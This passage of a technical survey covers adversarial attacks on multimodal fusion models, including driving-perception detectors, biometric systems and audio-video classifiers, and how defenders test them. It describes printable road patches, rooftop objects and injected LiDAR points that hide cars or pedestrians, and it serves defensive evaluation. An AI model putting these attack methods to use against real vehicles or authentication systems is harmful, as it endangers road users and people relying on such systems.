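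The score gap is a better basis for the estimate than the training loss. With two classes, both give the same share because the loss gradient is the score gap's gradient times a common factor. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the score gap gradients for all the rival classes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also note that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant changes the loss but doesn't affect the network's decisions.

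A second method uses the full-access test. Running that test over many budgets shows the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded for each input. Dividing that budget by the input's gradient share estimates the margin for the restricted attacker. The estimate accounts for some of the network's curvature, because the full-access margin comes from an actual attack and only the correction is linear. It assumes that the full-access test used a sensible common scale for the inputs.

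Each input should be assessed with its own share, because an average share can give wrong predictions. Suppose half the scenes are in daylight, where the camera's share is 0.8, and half are at night, where it is 0.1. The full-access margin is 0.02 in every scene. The average share is 0.45, so a budget of 0.04 gives an effective budget of 0.018, which is below the margin, and every attack is predicted to fail. But dividing the margin by each scene's own share gives restricted margins of 0.025 by day and 0.2 by night, so the attack succeeds in all the daylight scenes. With a budget of 0.05, the average share predicts success everywhere, which is wrong for the night scenes.

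### When the gradient misleads

A gradient can be zero even though the model is sensitive. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, examined CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an input to estimate how large a change the model can withstand. He put a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. Rounding to 255 steps barely affects the network's performance, but the output is now flat between the steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and CLEVER would rate the network as highly robust.

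Smoothing the steps doesn't solve the problem. If each jump becomes a ramp that takes up a fifth of the step, the gradient is still zero for four samples in five and is five times too large for the rest.

Goodfellow's second example is saturation. The output of some network units flattens out at extreme values, and the computer may round the tiny remaining gradient to exactly zero. He stresses that such failures give no warning. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in trained classifiers for voting data. Two of the networks often gave one answer the maximum confidence, and their gradients vanished during the attack. The paper traces this to the limits of floating-point arithmetic and avoids it with a modified loss.

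Masking is especially misleading in a multimodal system because it may affect only one input. If the software rounds the camera image inside the model but not the LiDAR data, the camera's measured share is 0 and LiDAR's is 1, whatever the real risk. Saturation in the final output distorts the shares less, since it shrinks all the gradients by the same factor until they round to zero.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) reduces these problems by using the scores before the final squashing step and by sampling gradients at many slightly altered inputs. Both measures work equally well for the gradient share. Layers with no usable gradient, such as one that reduces an image's colour depth, need separate treatment. Goodfellow suggests removing the rounding step before measuring, if the user knows it is there.

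Some inputs can't be changed by small amounts. Swapping one word for another is a large change, so a gradient computed at the original word may not predict its effect. LiDAR has a similar problem because the gradient covers only the movement of existing points, and an attacker might add new ones. In these cases it is safer to run the model on a sample of the permitted changes and record how far each one moves the score gap.

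When the budget is large, the gradient-based estimate can be too high or too low. It can be too high because a fusion model may limit how much any one sensor can contribute. If the camera has a gradient of 2 but can lower the score by at most 0.1, a budget of 0.2 gives a predicted drop of 0.4, four times the largest possible drop. The estimate is too low for the score $1 - c^2$ at $c = 0$, where the predicted drop is zero but a budget of 0.2 can lower the score by 0.04.

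Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that the terms left out of the linear approximation can dominate when a change isn't tiny. Those terms did not dominate in their own tests on CIFAR-10 images, where vulnerability closely tracked average gradient size across networks trained in several ways. But those tests used changes of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, and the changes in a physical attack can be much larger. A shift of three metres on a depth scale of 80 metres is nearly 4 per cent of the range.

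A quick check catches many of these failures. The defender changes one sensor's data by a tenth of its budget in the direction the gradient indicates, reruns the model and compares the fall in the score gap with the predicted fall, then repeats this at the full budget. If the two differ at the small step, the likely cause is masking or a mistake in the units. If the prediction holds at the small step but not at the full budget, the boundary is too curved or the budget too large for the share to be useful. When masking has set a whole block's gradient to zero, the gradient gives no direction, so the defender should also try several random changes to that sensor. These should barely change the score if the model really ignores the sensor.

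## Attacking one modality at a time

The last two sections described ways to predict the damage from a partial-access attack. A defender who has the model can also measure it by attacking one modality and leaving the others unchanged. Each success is an actual input that the model gets wrong, so the measured rate, unlike an estimate, is guaranteed to be a lower limit on the risk at the attack budget tested.

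### Running the test

The test needs recordings in which every sensor captured the same scene. For each scene, the defender fixes the other modalities at their recorded values and runs PGD on the chosen one, within that modality's perturbation budget. The loss must be computed on the fused model's output so that the gradient passes back through the fusion step. An attack on the camera's network alone finds an image that causes an error in that network, but to cause an error in the fused model, the image's effect must outweigh the LiDAR and radar data from the same moment.

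PGD's step size needs resetting for each modality. It also helps to run PGD from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

The defender then repeats the attack for every modality and every combination in the threat model. Counting single sensors, three sensors have seven combinations and ten have 1,023, although an attacker can usually reach only a few of them. Testing the sensors one at a time isn't enough. The toy car withstood an attack on each of its three sensors alone, but failed when the attacker changed LiDAR and either of the other two together.

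Testing attacks on combinations of sensors can also reveal a faulty search. Controlling an additional sensor never makes the best possible attack weaker, so if the attack on camera and radar succeeds less often than the attack on the camera alone, PGD has missed a stronger attack on the pair. The defender can then rerun PGD on both sensors, starting from the altered image that the camera-only attack found.

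Finally, the defender varies the budget from well below the plausible value to well above it and checks that the success rate never falls as the budget grows. At the top of the range, the defender also checks that the attack does at least as much harm as replacing the camera image with a random one from a different scene, since an attacker with an unlimited budget could make that swap.

Different attacks break different inputs, so their results need combining. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) attacked the images given to 18 models that answer questions about pictures, and kept the questions fixed. It counts an input as broken if any of its attacks broke it. This is the right rule for a risk assessment, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

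### What to compare the result with

Suppose a model is right on 40 per cent of inputs while the camera is under attack. Judging how serious this is requires several other measurements, starting with the model's accuracy on clean inputs. The attack has done far more damage if that accuracy was 90 per cent than if it was 45.

Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much of the harm comes from the attacker's choice of direction. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the defender moves every number in the modality up or down by the full $\varepsilon$ at random. Noise should be hundreds of times less effective than an attack on a large image, by the earlier reasoning. An attack that barely beats noise is probably a bad one, unless the noise alone already makes the model fail. The noise has to go into the same raw input as the attack. *MER-DG* (2026), a study of models for video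 and sound, adds it to one modality's features instead, which tests only the layers from the fusion step onwards.

To test whether fusion helped, the defender can compare the fused model with one that uses only the attacked modality. The defender creates a new attack against the single-modality model, with the same budget, and measures the share of previously correct answers that each model loses. If the fused model loses as large a share as the single-modality model, the clean inputs gave no protection.

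The next comparison is with a model trained without the attacked modality, which shows how well a model can do with the clean inputs alone. If the fused model under attack does worse than this, the altered input is overriding good evidence as well as failing to add any. *MER-DG* instead blanks a modality in the finished model by setting one encoder's output to zero. This is not an equivalent test, because a model that has always had every input may handle a blank one badly.

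A full-access attack gives the upper limit on the damage, and the gap between it and the single-modality result shows how much protection restricted access gives, provided both attacks have the same budget on the shared modality. In the sound-and-image classifier discussed earlier, Yang, Wei and colleagues measured 26.8 per cent accuracy when PGD changed both modalities and 11.0 per cent when it changed only the sound. The sound-only attack had an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, against 0.5 for the joint attack, so the gap between these results does not measure the effect of restricted access.

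*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) makes most of these comparisons on a single task, predicting whether the price of gold in Shanghai will rise or fall the next day. The models receive two images of the previous 15 trading days, one a chart of prices and volumes and the other a grid of technical indicators. Ma scores the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. The table gives the scores for a small network when PGD may change each pixel by up to 1/255.

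| Model | Clean | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 0.109 | −0.088 | – | – |
| Indicators only | 0.079 | – | −0.186 | – |
| Early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |

With early fusion, attacking the chart left the model no better off than a model that used only the chart. Late fusion did better, especially when the attack was on the indicators, but its score of 0.084 in that case was still below the 0.109 of a model that never used the indicators.

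A larger, pretrained network with late fusion did far worse. Its score fell from 0.095 to −0.959 when PGD changed the indicators by a quarter of one brightness level, and to −0.983 when it changed the chart too, so leaving the chart clean gave almost no protection. An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of a level, and Ma presents the attack as a stress test of the model, not something a trader could do. The models barely beat guessing on clean data, and their clean scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

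### Why one input can outweigh several clean ones

An earlier example showed that one manipulated score can outweigh two clean ones in an average. To find the tipping point, suppose three modalities each favour the right class over its rival by 2 points, and an attacker changes one of them so that it favours the right class by $c$ instead. The average becomes negative when

$$\frac{2 + 2 + c}{3} < 0, \quad\text{that is, when } c < -4.$$

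The attacker has to move that modality's score by more than 6 points, compared with 2 points for a model that uses the modality alone. In general, if a model averages $k$ modalities that each favour the right class by $m$, the attacker has to move one score by more than $km$. Averaging therefore offers real protection, but it won't stop an attacker who can move the score by 10 points.

Most networks produce scores with no upper or lower limit before the final step, so if a system averages these scores, one attacked modality may outweigh all the others. Averaging probabilities is somewhat safer because one modality can put the wrong class ahead by at most 1. If the right class leads by 0.6 in each of two clean modalities, a single attacked modality can't overturn the result, but it can if each lead is only 0.4.

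Concatenation, which joins the features of all the modalities into one long list, leaves the same opening. If a linear layer follows, the score gap between the two classes is

$$g = w_1 \cdot z_1 + w_2 \cdot z_2 + w_3 \cdot z_3 + b,$$

where $z_i$ are the features of modality $i$ and $w_i$ are learned weights. This is again a sum in which one term can outweigh the others. Further layers can make the relation more complicated, but ordinary training gives the network no reason to limit any one term, since its examples contain no manipulated inputs.

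Some models compute each modality's weight from the input itself, for example so that the camera counts for less at night. An attacker may then be able to raise the weight of the modality under attack as well as change its content. If the weights in the example become 0.8 for the attacked modality and 0.1 for each of the others, the decision flips once $c$ falls below −0.5, so the attacker has to lower $c$ by only 2.5 points instead of 6.

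Training can make the imbalance worse. Yang, Wei and colleagues point out that once one modality is reliable enough, a model learns little from the rest. The clean modalities then favour the right class only slightly, so the attack is easier. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a similar bound for late fusion with fixed weights, in which a larger lead for the right class within each modality makes the system more robust.

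More clean inputs do help if each contributes separately. Yang and colleagues gave action-recognition models several frames from a video and attacked only one. When a late-fusion model averaged its outputs over the frames, the attack cut its accuracy from 72.4 to 46.9 per cent with two frames, but only from 73.5 to 67.0 per cent with five. When an early-fusion model joined five frames before processing them, its accuracy fell from 70.9 to 22.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that early fusion lets the attacked frame affect the features the network extracts from the clean frames, while late fusion mostly prevents this.

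### A precedent in biometrics

Researchers in biometrics had already found that faking one input can defeat a system that checks several, such as a face and a fingerprint. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, gave two reasons to doubt that requiring both is safer than requiring one. A combined system has more points to attack, and an intruder may need to break only some of its parts.

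*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) studied what happens when an attacker successfully fakes one trait. According to *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, 2011), the experiment simulated a fake fingerprint that scored exactly as the real finger would. The system accepted far more impostors, whether it combined the two scores by a weighted sum or by a likelihood ratio.

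The likelihood ratio compares how probable the scores are for a genuine user ($G$) and for an impostor ($I$). If the two scores are independent, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(s_1 \mid G)}{p(s_1 \mid I)} + \log\frac{p(s_2 \mid G)}{p(s_2 \mid I)}.$$

Suppose the fake fingerprint's score is 1,000 times as probable for the genuine user, while the score from the impostor's own face is 100 times as probable for an impostor. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 10 to 1 in favour of accepting the impostor. This rule rejects the fewest genuine users for any given rate of false acceptance, provided that the score distributions are known exactly. But that result assumes that impostors present their own fingers, which isn't true when the fingerprint is fake.

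Akhtar and colleagues also varied the strength of the fake, which is close to varying the attacker's budget. Their "fake strength" $\alpha$ runs from 0, where a fake scores no better than the impostor's own trait, to 1, where it scores like the genuine user's trait. The average fake score is $\alpha\mu_G + (1-\alpha)\mu_I$, where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_I$ are the average scores for genuine users and impostors. Using face and fingerprint scores from 517 people, they found that the likelihood-ratio rule could be highly vulnerable even to weak fakes of one trait.

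Those fakes were simulated, but *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) used real ones and confirmed that one faked trait can defeat a face-and-fingerprint system. It also found that assuming the fake is a perfect copy can overstate the risk. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than those using a single biometric.

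### Nine attacks on models with three inputs

Yang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first experimental study of adversarial attacks on one modality of a fused neural network. They chose three tasks, each with three modalities, so that two inputs stayed clean when one was attacked. The first task was to name the action, as a verb and a noun, in kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. The second was to detect cars and other road users from a camera image and two depth maps, one from LiDAR and one computed from a pair of cameras. The third was to judge whether a speaker in a filmed movie review was positive or negative.

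The attack on each input except text used ten steps of PGD against the whole model under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The table shows the results for undefended models that concatenate features. The last column gives the clean result of a model trained on only the two modalities that were not attacked.

| Task and measure | Attacked input | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Trained without that input |
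|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, % correct | Video frames | 8/256 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 8/256 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.8 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Cars, average precision | Camera | 16/256 | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 16/256 | 93.5 | 1.58 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 16/256 | 93.5 | 3.57 | 92.8 |
| Sentiment, % correct | Sound | 0.8 | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 8/256 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
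| | Text | One word per sentence | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

In all nine cases, the fused model did worse under attack than a model that never used the attacked input. Car detection is the most striking case because the three inputs contain largely the same information. A camera-only detector scored 92.9, but the fused detector scored 1.58 when given a clean camera image and a manipulated LiDAR map.

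Guessing would be right on half of the sentiment clips, so 39.5 per cent accuracy under the text attack means that the attack often reversed the answer. Text was also the most informative modality. A model with text alone was right 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 for video and 59.3 for sound. But changing one word per sentence lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, compared with only 10 for training without text.

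Averaging the scores of three single-input models did not protect the system. When Yang and colleagues attacked any one input, accuracy on actions fell from 27.6 to 0.0 per cent. The clean inputs still had some effect. Under attack, the right verb ranked first in fewer than 1 per cent of clips, but it stayed among the top five in 48 to 64 per cent, compared with 21 to 25 per cent for concatenation. This is consistent with averaging, since two clean modalities can keep the right answer near the top of the list while the attacked one lifts a wrong answer above it.

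Yang and colleagues also attacked the features directly, just before the fusion step, and accuracy on actions again fell to zero. Like the networks that process each sensor, the fusion step is therefore a weak point, because it does not limit the effect of bad features.

Each attack is reported at a single budget. An accuracy of 0.0 per cent means that this budget was large enough, but a tenth of it might have done almost as well or might have failed. The changes were also digital, and an attacker at the roadside has less control over each pixel.

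### Attacks made without knowledge of the fusion step

The attacks in the table used the full model and the clean inputs from the other two sensors. To find out how much this knowledge matters, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of one modality, attacked that classifier instead, and passed the altered input to the fused model along with the two clean ones. Accuracy on actions fell from 30.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent when the altered input was video frames, 0.1 per cent when it was motion and 0.4 per cent when it was sound.

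An attacker may therefore not need to know how a system combines its sensors or what the other sensors recorded. Keeping the fusion step secret would have done little to protect these models. However, the attacker had the same feature extractors as the target, and results with other networks are weaker.

In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained eight sound-and-video models with different networks and fusion steps. A one-step attack on both modalities succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time against the model it was made for, and 31.7 per cent of the time on average against the other seven. An attack designed to transfer between models succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time across all eight, so the 31.7 per cent figure reflects one simple method and is not an upper limit. Systems built on published feature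 extractors are closer to Yang and colleagues' case, because the attacker can download the same extractors.

### The weakest modality differs between models

Later measurements do not support the idea that one kind of input is always the weakest. Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier, trained on the Kinetics-Sounds clips, was weakest on sound. They also found sound weakest in a transformer, a different kind of network, trained on the VGGSound clips. The transformer classified 43.1 per cent of clips correctly under a PGD attack on the images and 22.8 per cent under one on the sound.

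Zhang, Liang and colleagues also used Kinetics-Sounds, but one of their models relied mainly on the images. They hid random stretches of the sound or the video, up to 30 per cent of the clip, and found that hiding video reduced accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points more than hiding sound did. The two studies used different networks to process the images and sound, which may explain the difference. The studies also measured different things, since hiding part of a recording differs from attacking it.

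Results for speech and text vary as well. Yang and colleagues' sentiment model was weakest on text, while *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* found video the most vulnerable in a different model for a similar task. That paper attacked features, with a budget proportional to their size, so attacks that change single words or pixels could produce a different ranking. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that even among large language models that accept sound and images, the most effective channel for an attack depends on the model, the dataset and the type of question. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes uneven vulnerability across modalities and links it to the encoders and the fusion step. Defenders can't rely on a ranking from a published study of another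 model, so they should test their own and repeat the test after replacing an encoder.

### When the test and the estimate disagree

The defender now has two figures for each modality: the success rate of the direct attack and the estimate scaled down from the full-access test. If the direct rate is clearly higher, the estimate is too low, because the attack actually achieved that rate. If the direct rate is lower, the attack may be too weak or the estimate too high. Plotting both rates against the budget is usually more informative than comparing them at a single budget.

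When the direct rate is lower, the first explanation to rule out is a weak attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran two standard versions of PGD with 40 steps each, one aimed at the image encoder and one at the full answer. They then added a version aimed at the first point where the right answer and a chosen wrong answer differ. Depending on the type of model, 15 to 25 per cent of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly survived both standard attacks but not the third. A defender who ran only the first two would have reported a risk that was much too low, possibly without seeing any sign of a problem in those runs.

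More steps do not always make an attack stronger. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that a many-step attack sometimes did worse than a single-step one, even on the model it was made for. They think it gets stuck at a point where every small step makes the attack weaker. In that case, new starting points or a different loss may help more than a longer run.

Masked gradients are harder to notice because they can reduce both the harm PGD does and the gradient share. Both depend on the gradient, so their agreement is not independent evidence of safety. An attack built on another model and transferred to the target provides a check. It should normally do less harm than a direct attack, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 per cent under transferred attacks and 0.0 per cent under direct ones. If the transferred attack does more harm, the target's gradients are probably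 misleading.

Attacking a different part of a model can also show that it is less robust than it seemed. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* describes a model whose training penalised the product of feature size and gradient size. The model was right on 75.8 per cent of inputs when PGD attacked its features, but on only 7.2 per cent when PGD attacked the raw inputs. The paper concludes that the model had adapted to the limit on the feature attack, which was proportional to the size of the features. A model could therefore appear robust by making its features smaller. The raw-input attack may have produced values that no real sensor would record, but the gap is still large enough to show that the first result was unreliable.

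Curvature and a wrong gradient share affect the plot differently. If the decision boundary curves, the direct rate and the estimate should agree at small budgets and separate as the budget grows. The direct rate falls below the estimate if the boundary bends away from the attacker, and rises above it if the boundary bends closer.

Using the wrong share shifts the whole estimated curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the defender estimates that half the inputs will fail at a budget of 0.04, but the direct attack reaches half at 0.02, and the curves differ by the same factor of two at every other success rate, then the true share is about twice the one the defender used. The cause could be a mistake in the units, or a share calculated by counting inputs when the sensor matters more than its number of inputs suggests. If the factor varies between groups of scenes, such as day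 and night, the defender has probably used an average share instead of a separate one for each scene. Until the cause is clear, it is safer to plan with the higher of the two success rates.

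## Interpreting tests of camera, LiDAR and radar systems

In some published tests of driving perception, a second sensor reduces the effect of an attack on the first, while in others it barely helps. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the tests, so a defender has to understand the setup before applying a result to another car.

### Blurred images and missing radar points

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with six cameras, LiDAR and radar. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to everything in the image. The tests disturbed one sensor at a time, using eight kinds of blur and distortion for the camera and three kinds of error for radar. One of the camera disturbances, vertical motion blur, imitates what happens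 when sound waves shake a camera's stabiliser.

The table gives the results for the strongest setting of that blur and for two of the radar disturbances. The first two rows show mean average precision, where higher is better. The other three show the average depth error, where lower is better. (RC-PDA has two entries in the camera results, and these figures come from the more accurate one.)

| Model | Clean, camera tests | Vertical motion blur | Clean, radar tests | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
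|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| CRN | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.530 |
| RC-PDA | 0.83 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Cam&mmWave | 2.04 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| DORN | 2.38 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.64 |

The blur lowered both detectors' scores by a quarter and multiplied the depth models' errors by 2.7 to 5.1. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points worsened every model's result by only 2 to 4 per cent. Wrong radar distances did more harm than missing points, mainly to the depth models, whose errors grew by 13 to 21 per cent.

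Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to how these models use radar. A camera image is dense, while radar returns only a scattering of points, so the models rely mainly on image features. The models also filter the radar data. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The depth models use only points they can match confidently to part of the image. The models then give the remaining points learned weights, so doubtful ones count for less. Bad radar data harms depth models more because they use its distances directly.

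The clean scores in the table differ between the camera tests and the radar tests, so each result needs to be compared with the clean score from the same set of tests. Comparing CRN's score under blur with the clean score from the radar tests would give a loss of 38 per cent instead of 25. Comparing its score after radar points are removed with the clean score from the camera tests would suggest that losing radar data improves detection by 18 per cent.

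Small differences within one set of tests also need caution. Adding 10 per cent more radar points, all false, raised RADIANT's score from 0.380 to 0.386 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.582. False points are unlikely to help a detector, so changes of this size are probably due to chance. Removing 70 per cent of the points changed RADIANT's score by only 0.010, compared with 0.006 for adding the false points.

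The most likely explanation for the loss of a quarter under blur is that the front view had become almost useless and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images. At their strongest settings, seven of the eight camera disturbances left RADIANT with a score between 0.270 and 0.272, although they distort the image in quite different ways. If this explanation is right, the size of the loss depends more on how many objects appear in the front view than on how well radar compensates for a bad image.

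### Why a small radar effect does not make radar safe

Zhou and colleagues used fixed disturbances, but an attack optimised against the models could do more harm through either sensor. The difference may be especially large for radar. A filter that discards points far from any proposed object works well against false points scattered at random, but an attacker who knows about the filter would try to create points that pass it. Losing 70 per cent of the points at random leaves most objects with some radar support, but an attacker might need to suppress only the few points that belong to one car.

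The objects that Zhu and colleagues optimised to fool camera, LiDAR and radar together, described earlier, cut radar's detection of the target car from every frame to none. Their system ran a separate detector on the radar data, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the five fusion models, but it shows that radar perception can fail badly under a deliberate attack.

Blur and missing radar points also have no common scale, so the experiment can't show that the camera is the weaker sensor at equal effort, only that ordinary-looking camera faults can severely impair these five models even when their radar works perfectly.

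Camera-radar models depend on the camera, but models that use LiDAR can depend on the LiDAR instead. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that the camera-LiDAR methods of the time inevitably failed when the LiDAR malfunctioned.

### Attacking the less useful sensor

Cheng and colleagues attacked camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera, although it was the less useful sensor. BEVFusion-PKU, one of the models they attacked, has published nuScenes scores of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with cameras alone. In their tests, replacing random LiDAR points with noise also degraded the fusion models more than replacing random pixels did. A defender who judged the sensors by those two measures would have concentrated on protecting the LiDAR.

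Their attack has two stages. The first looks for the parts of the image where a change does most damage. It adjusts an image change $p$ together with a mask $M$, which sets how strongly the change applies at each place, to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}.$$

The first term is small when the model's detection scores are low, and the second is small when the mask is mostly empty. The mask therefore stays strong only where the change lowers the first term by more than it raises the second, so it shows where the model is sensitive. If the mask's average strength on objects is more than three times that on the background, Cheng and colleagues call the model object-sensitive, and otherwise globally sensitive. The second stage designs a printable patch to go either on the road or on the object that the attacker wants to hide, depending on the type of model.

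"Fusion Is Not Enough: Single Modal Attacks on Fusion Models for 3D Object Detection" tested six fusion models and one camera-only model, BEVFormer. A 2-by-2.5-metre patch on the road cut the mean average precision of BEVFusion-PKU from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of BEVFusion-MIT from 0.886 to 0.553. These were the two globally sensitive models, meaning that the patch affected the detection of objects it didn't touch. The scores of the other five models changed by less than 2 per cent.

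A patch covering about a ninth of a vehicle's rear lowered the vehicle's average detection score in the six fusion models from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. Detection of other objects hardly changed. The vehicle's score fell by 90 per cent in the camera-only model and by 69 to 89 per cent in the fusion models, so clean LiDAR data gave only modest protection.

The image network seems to determine how far a patch's effect spreads. Both globally sensitive models process images with a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. Most of the object-sensitive models use a ResNet, whose small filters focus on local detail. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. A defender can therefore change a model's exposure to patches on the road without altering the fusion step.

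The headline figures come from two recordings, one for the road patch and one for the vehicle patch. The road patch recording is of a car waiting at a traffic light. The patch was designed on the first 245 frames and tested on the other 245, so the test included new traffic but not a new street. The damage also depends on distance. In a further test with a larger patch, the damage to BEVFusion-PKU was 59 to 71 per cent when the patch lay 7 to 9 metres ahead, but 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10.

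For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch, used a phone to photograph three pedestrians near it, and replaced the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The pedestrians' average detection score was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other people had stood in similar positions. This reasonably approximates a sensor that the attacker can't affect, but the test didn't use a complete car.

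*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) found that a second sensor gave one earlier fusion model limited protection against several kinds of attack on the image.

### Which sensor's data causes the failure

Two studies placed an object on the roof of a car, optimised it to hide the car, and traced the resulting failures to one sensor. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, attacked a fusion detector called MMF on two sets of recordings, the widely used public set KITTI and the larger XENITH. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, used KITTI to compare EPNet, which fuses image and LiDAR features, with Frustum PointNet, a cascaded model. A cascaded model first finds cars in the image, then examines only the LiDAR points in the matching direction.

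Each study designed a single object to work on any car and inserted it into the recordings by simulation. The table shows the percentage of previously detected cars that each object hid.

| Object on the roof | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH | EPNet | Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| Optimised against LiDAR processing | 8.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 34.2 |
| Optimised against image processing | 26.1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
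| Optimised against both | 32.8 | 43.2 | 63.2 | 55.6 |

The top row is needed to interpret the others. An object optimised against EPNet's LiDAR processing hid 5.9 per cent of cars, but a plain grey sphere hid 5.5 per cent, so the optimisation added almost nothing. The sphere did far more harm to Frustum PointNet. For the cars that are easiest to see, it lowered average precision from 91 to 53, and the full attack lowered it to 29, so about 60 per cent of the apparent damage came from having any object on the roof. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the model performed poorly with extra objects because it was trained on small regions that contained little besides a car.

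Image features caused most of the failures in the fusion models, but an attack that seems harmless alone can make another much more effective. On EPNet, optimising against LiDAR alone gained less than half a percentage point over the sphere, yet attacking both sensors raised the share of cars hidden by almost 15 percentage points compared with attacking the image alone. This fits the earlier calculation, in which effects from several sensors add up until they cross a threshold. Part of the gain may instead come through the camera, because the joint attack could change the object's shape as well as its colours, and shape also affects the camera image.

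For the same reason, these are not quite single-modality attacks. When Tu and colleagues targeted one sensor, the object still appeared in the data from both, as a real object would. The results show which kind of processing the attack exploited, but not what an attacker could do by changing the image without affecting the LiDAR data.

Both studies also count a car as hidden unless the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than 0.7, where the overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a car seen from above might be 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. If the model predicts a box of the right size but 80 centimetres too far forward, the boxes share 6.4 square metres and cover 9.6. The overlap is then 0.67, so the car counts as hidden although the model has found it. Abdelfattah and colleagues note that Frustum PointNet still found most cars by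 a looser standard, because it treats every region it examines as containing one.

Objects can also create false detections. MMF combines its sensors by projecting each LiDAR point into the image and attaching image features to it. A point far behind the car can land on or next to the object's pixels and take on the object's features, causing the model to falsely detect a vehicle in the distance. On XENITH, the fully optimised object caused at least one false detection in 11.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.2 per cent for a random object.

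### When LiDAR alone is enough

A clean camera image doesn't always protect a fusion model from a LiDAR attack, despite the weak LiDAR results in the table. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added false points above a car, as a laser aimed at the sensor might, and left the image unchanged. With 20 points, the attack hid 39 of 100 randomly chosen KITTI cars from a fusion model called MVX-Net, and with 200 points it hid 99.

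To match the limits of a real sensor, each point had to lie on one of the LiDAR's beams, no beam could carry two points, and all the points had to fall within a narrow horizontal angle. But the experiment ran entirely in simulation, with full knowledge of the model. Yang, Ji and colleagues also fitted the points to each car separately, whereas the rooftop objects had to be solid shapes that worked on thousands of cars. These looser constraints probably explain much of the gap between 99 per cent and the 8 per cent that a LiDAR-optimised object achieved on the same recordings, although the two fusion models also differ.

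Distant cars were easier to hide than near ones. Yang, Ji and colleagues attribute this to near cars returning more genuine points. The success rates include no comparison with randomly placed points, so they don't show how much of the effect came from clutter alone. Clutter can matter, as the sphere on the roofs of the cars in the Frustum PointNet tests showed.

### Evidence that fusion helps

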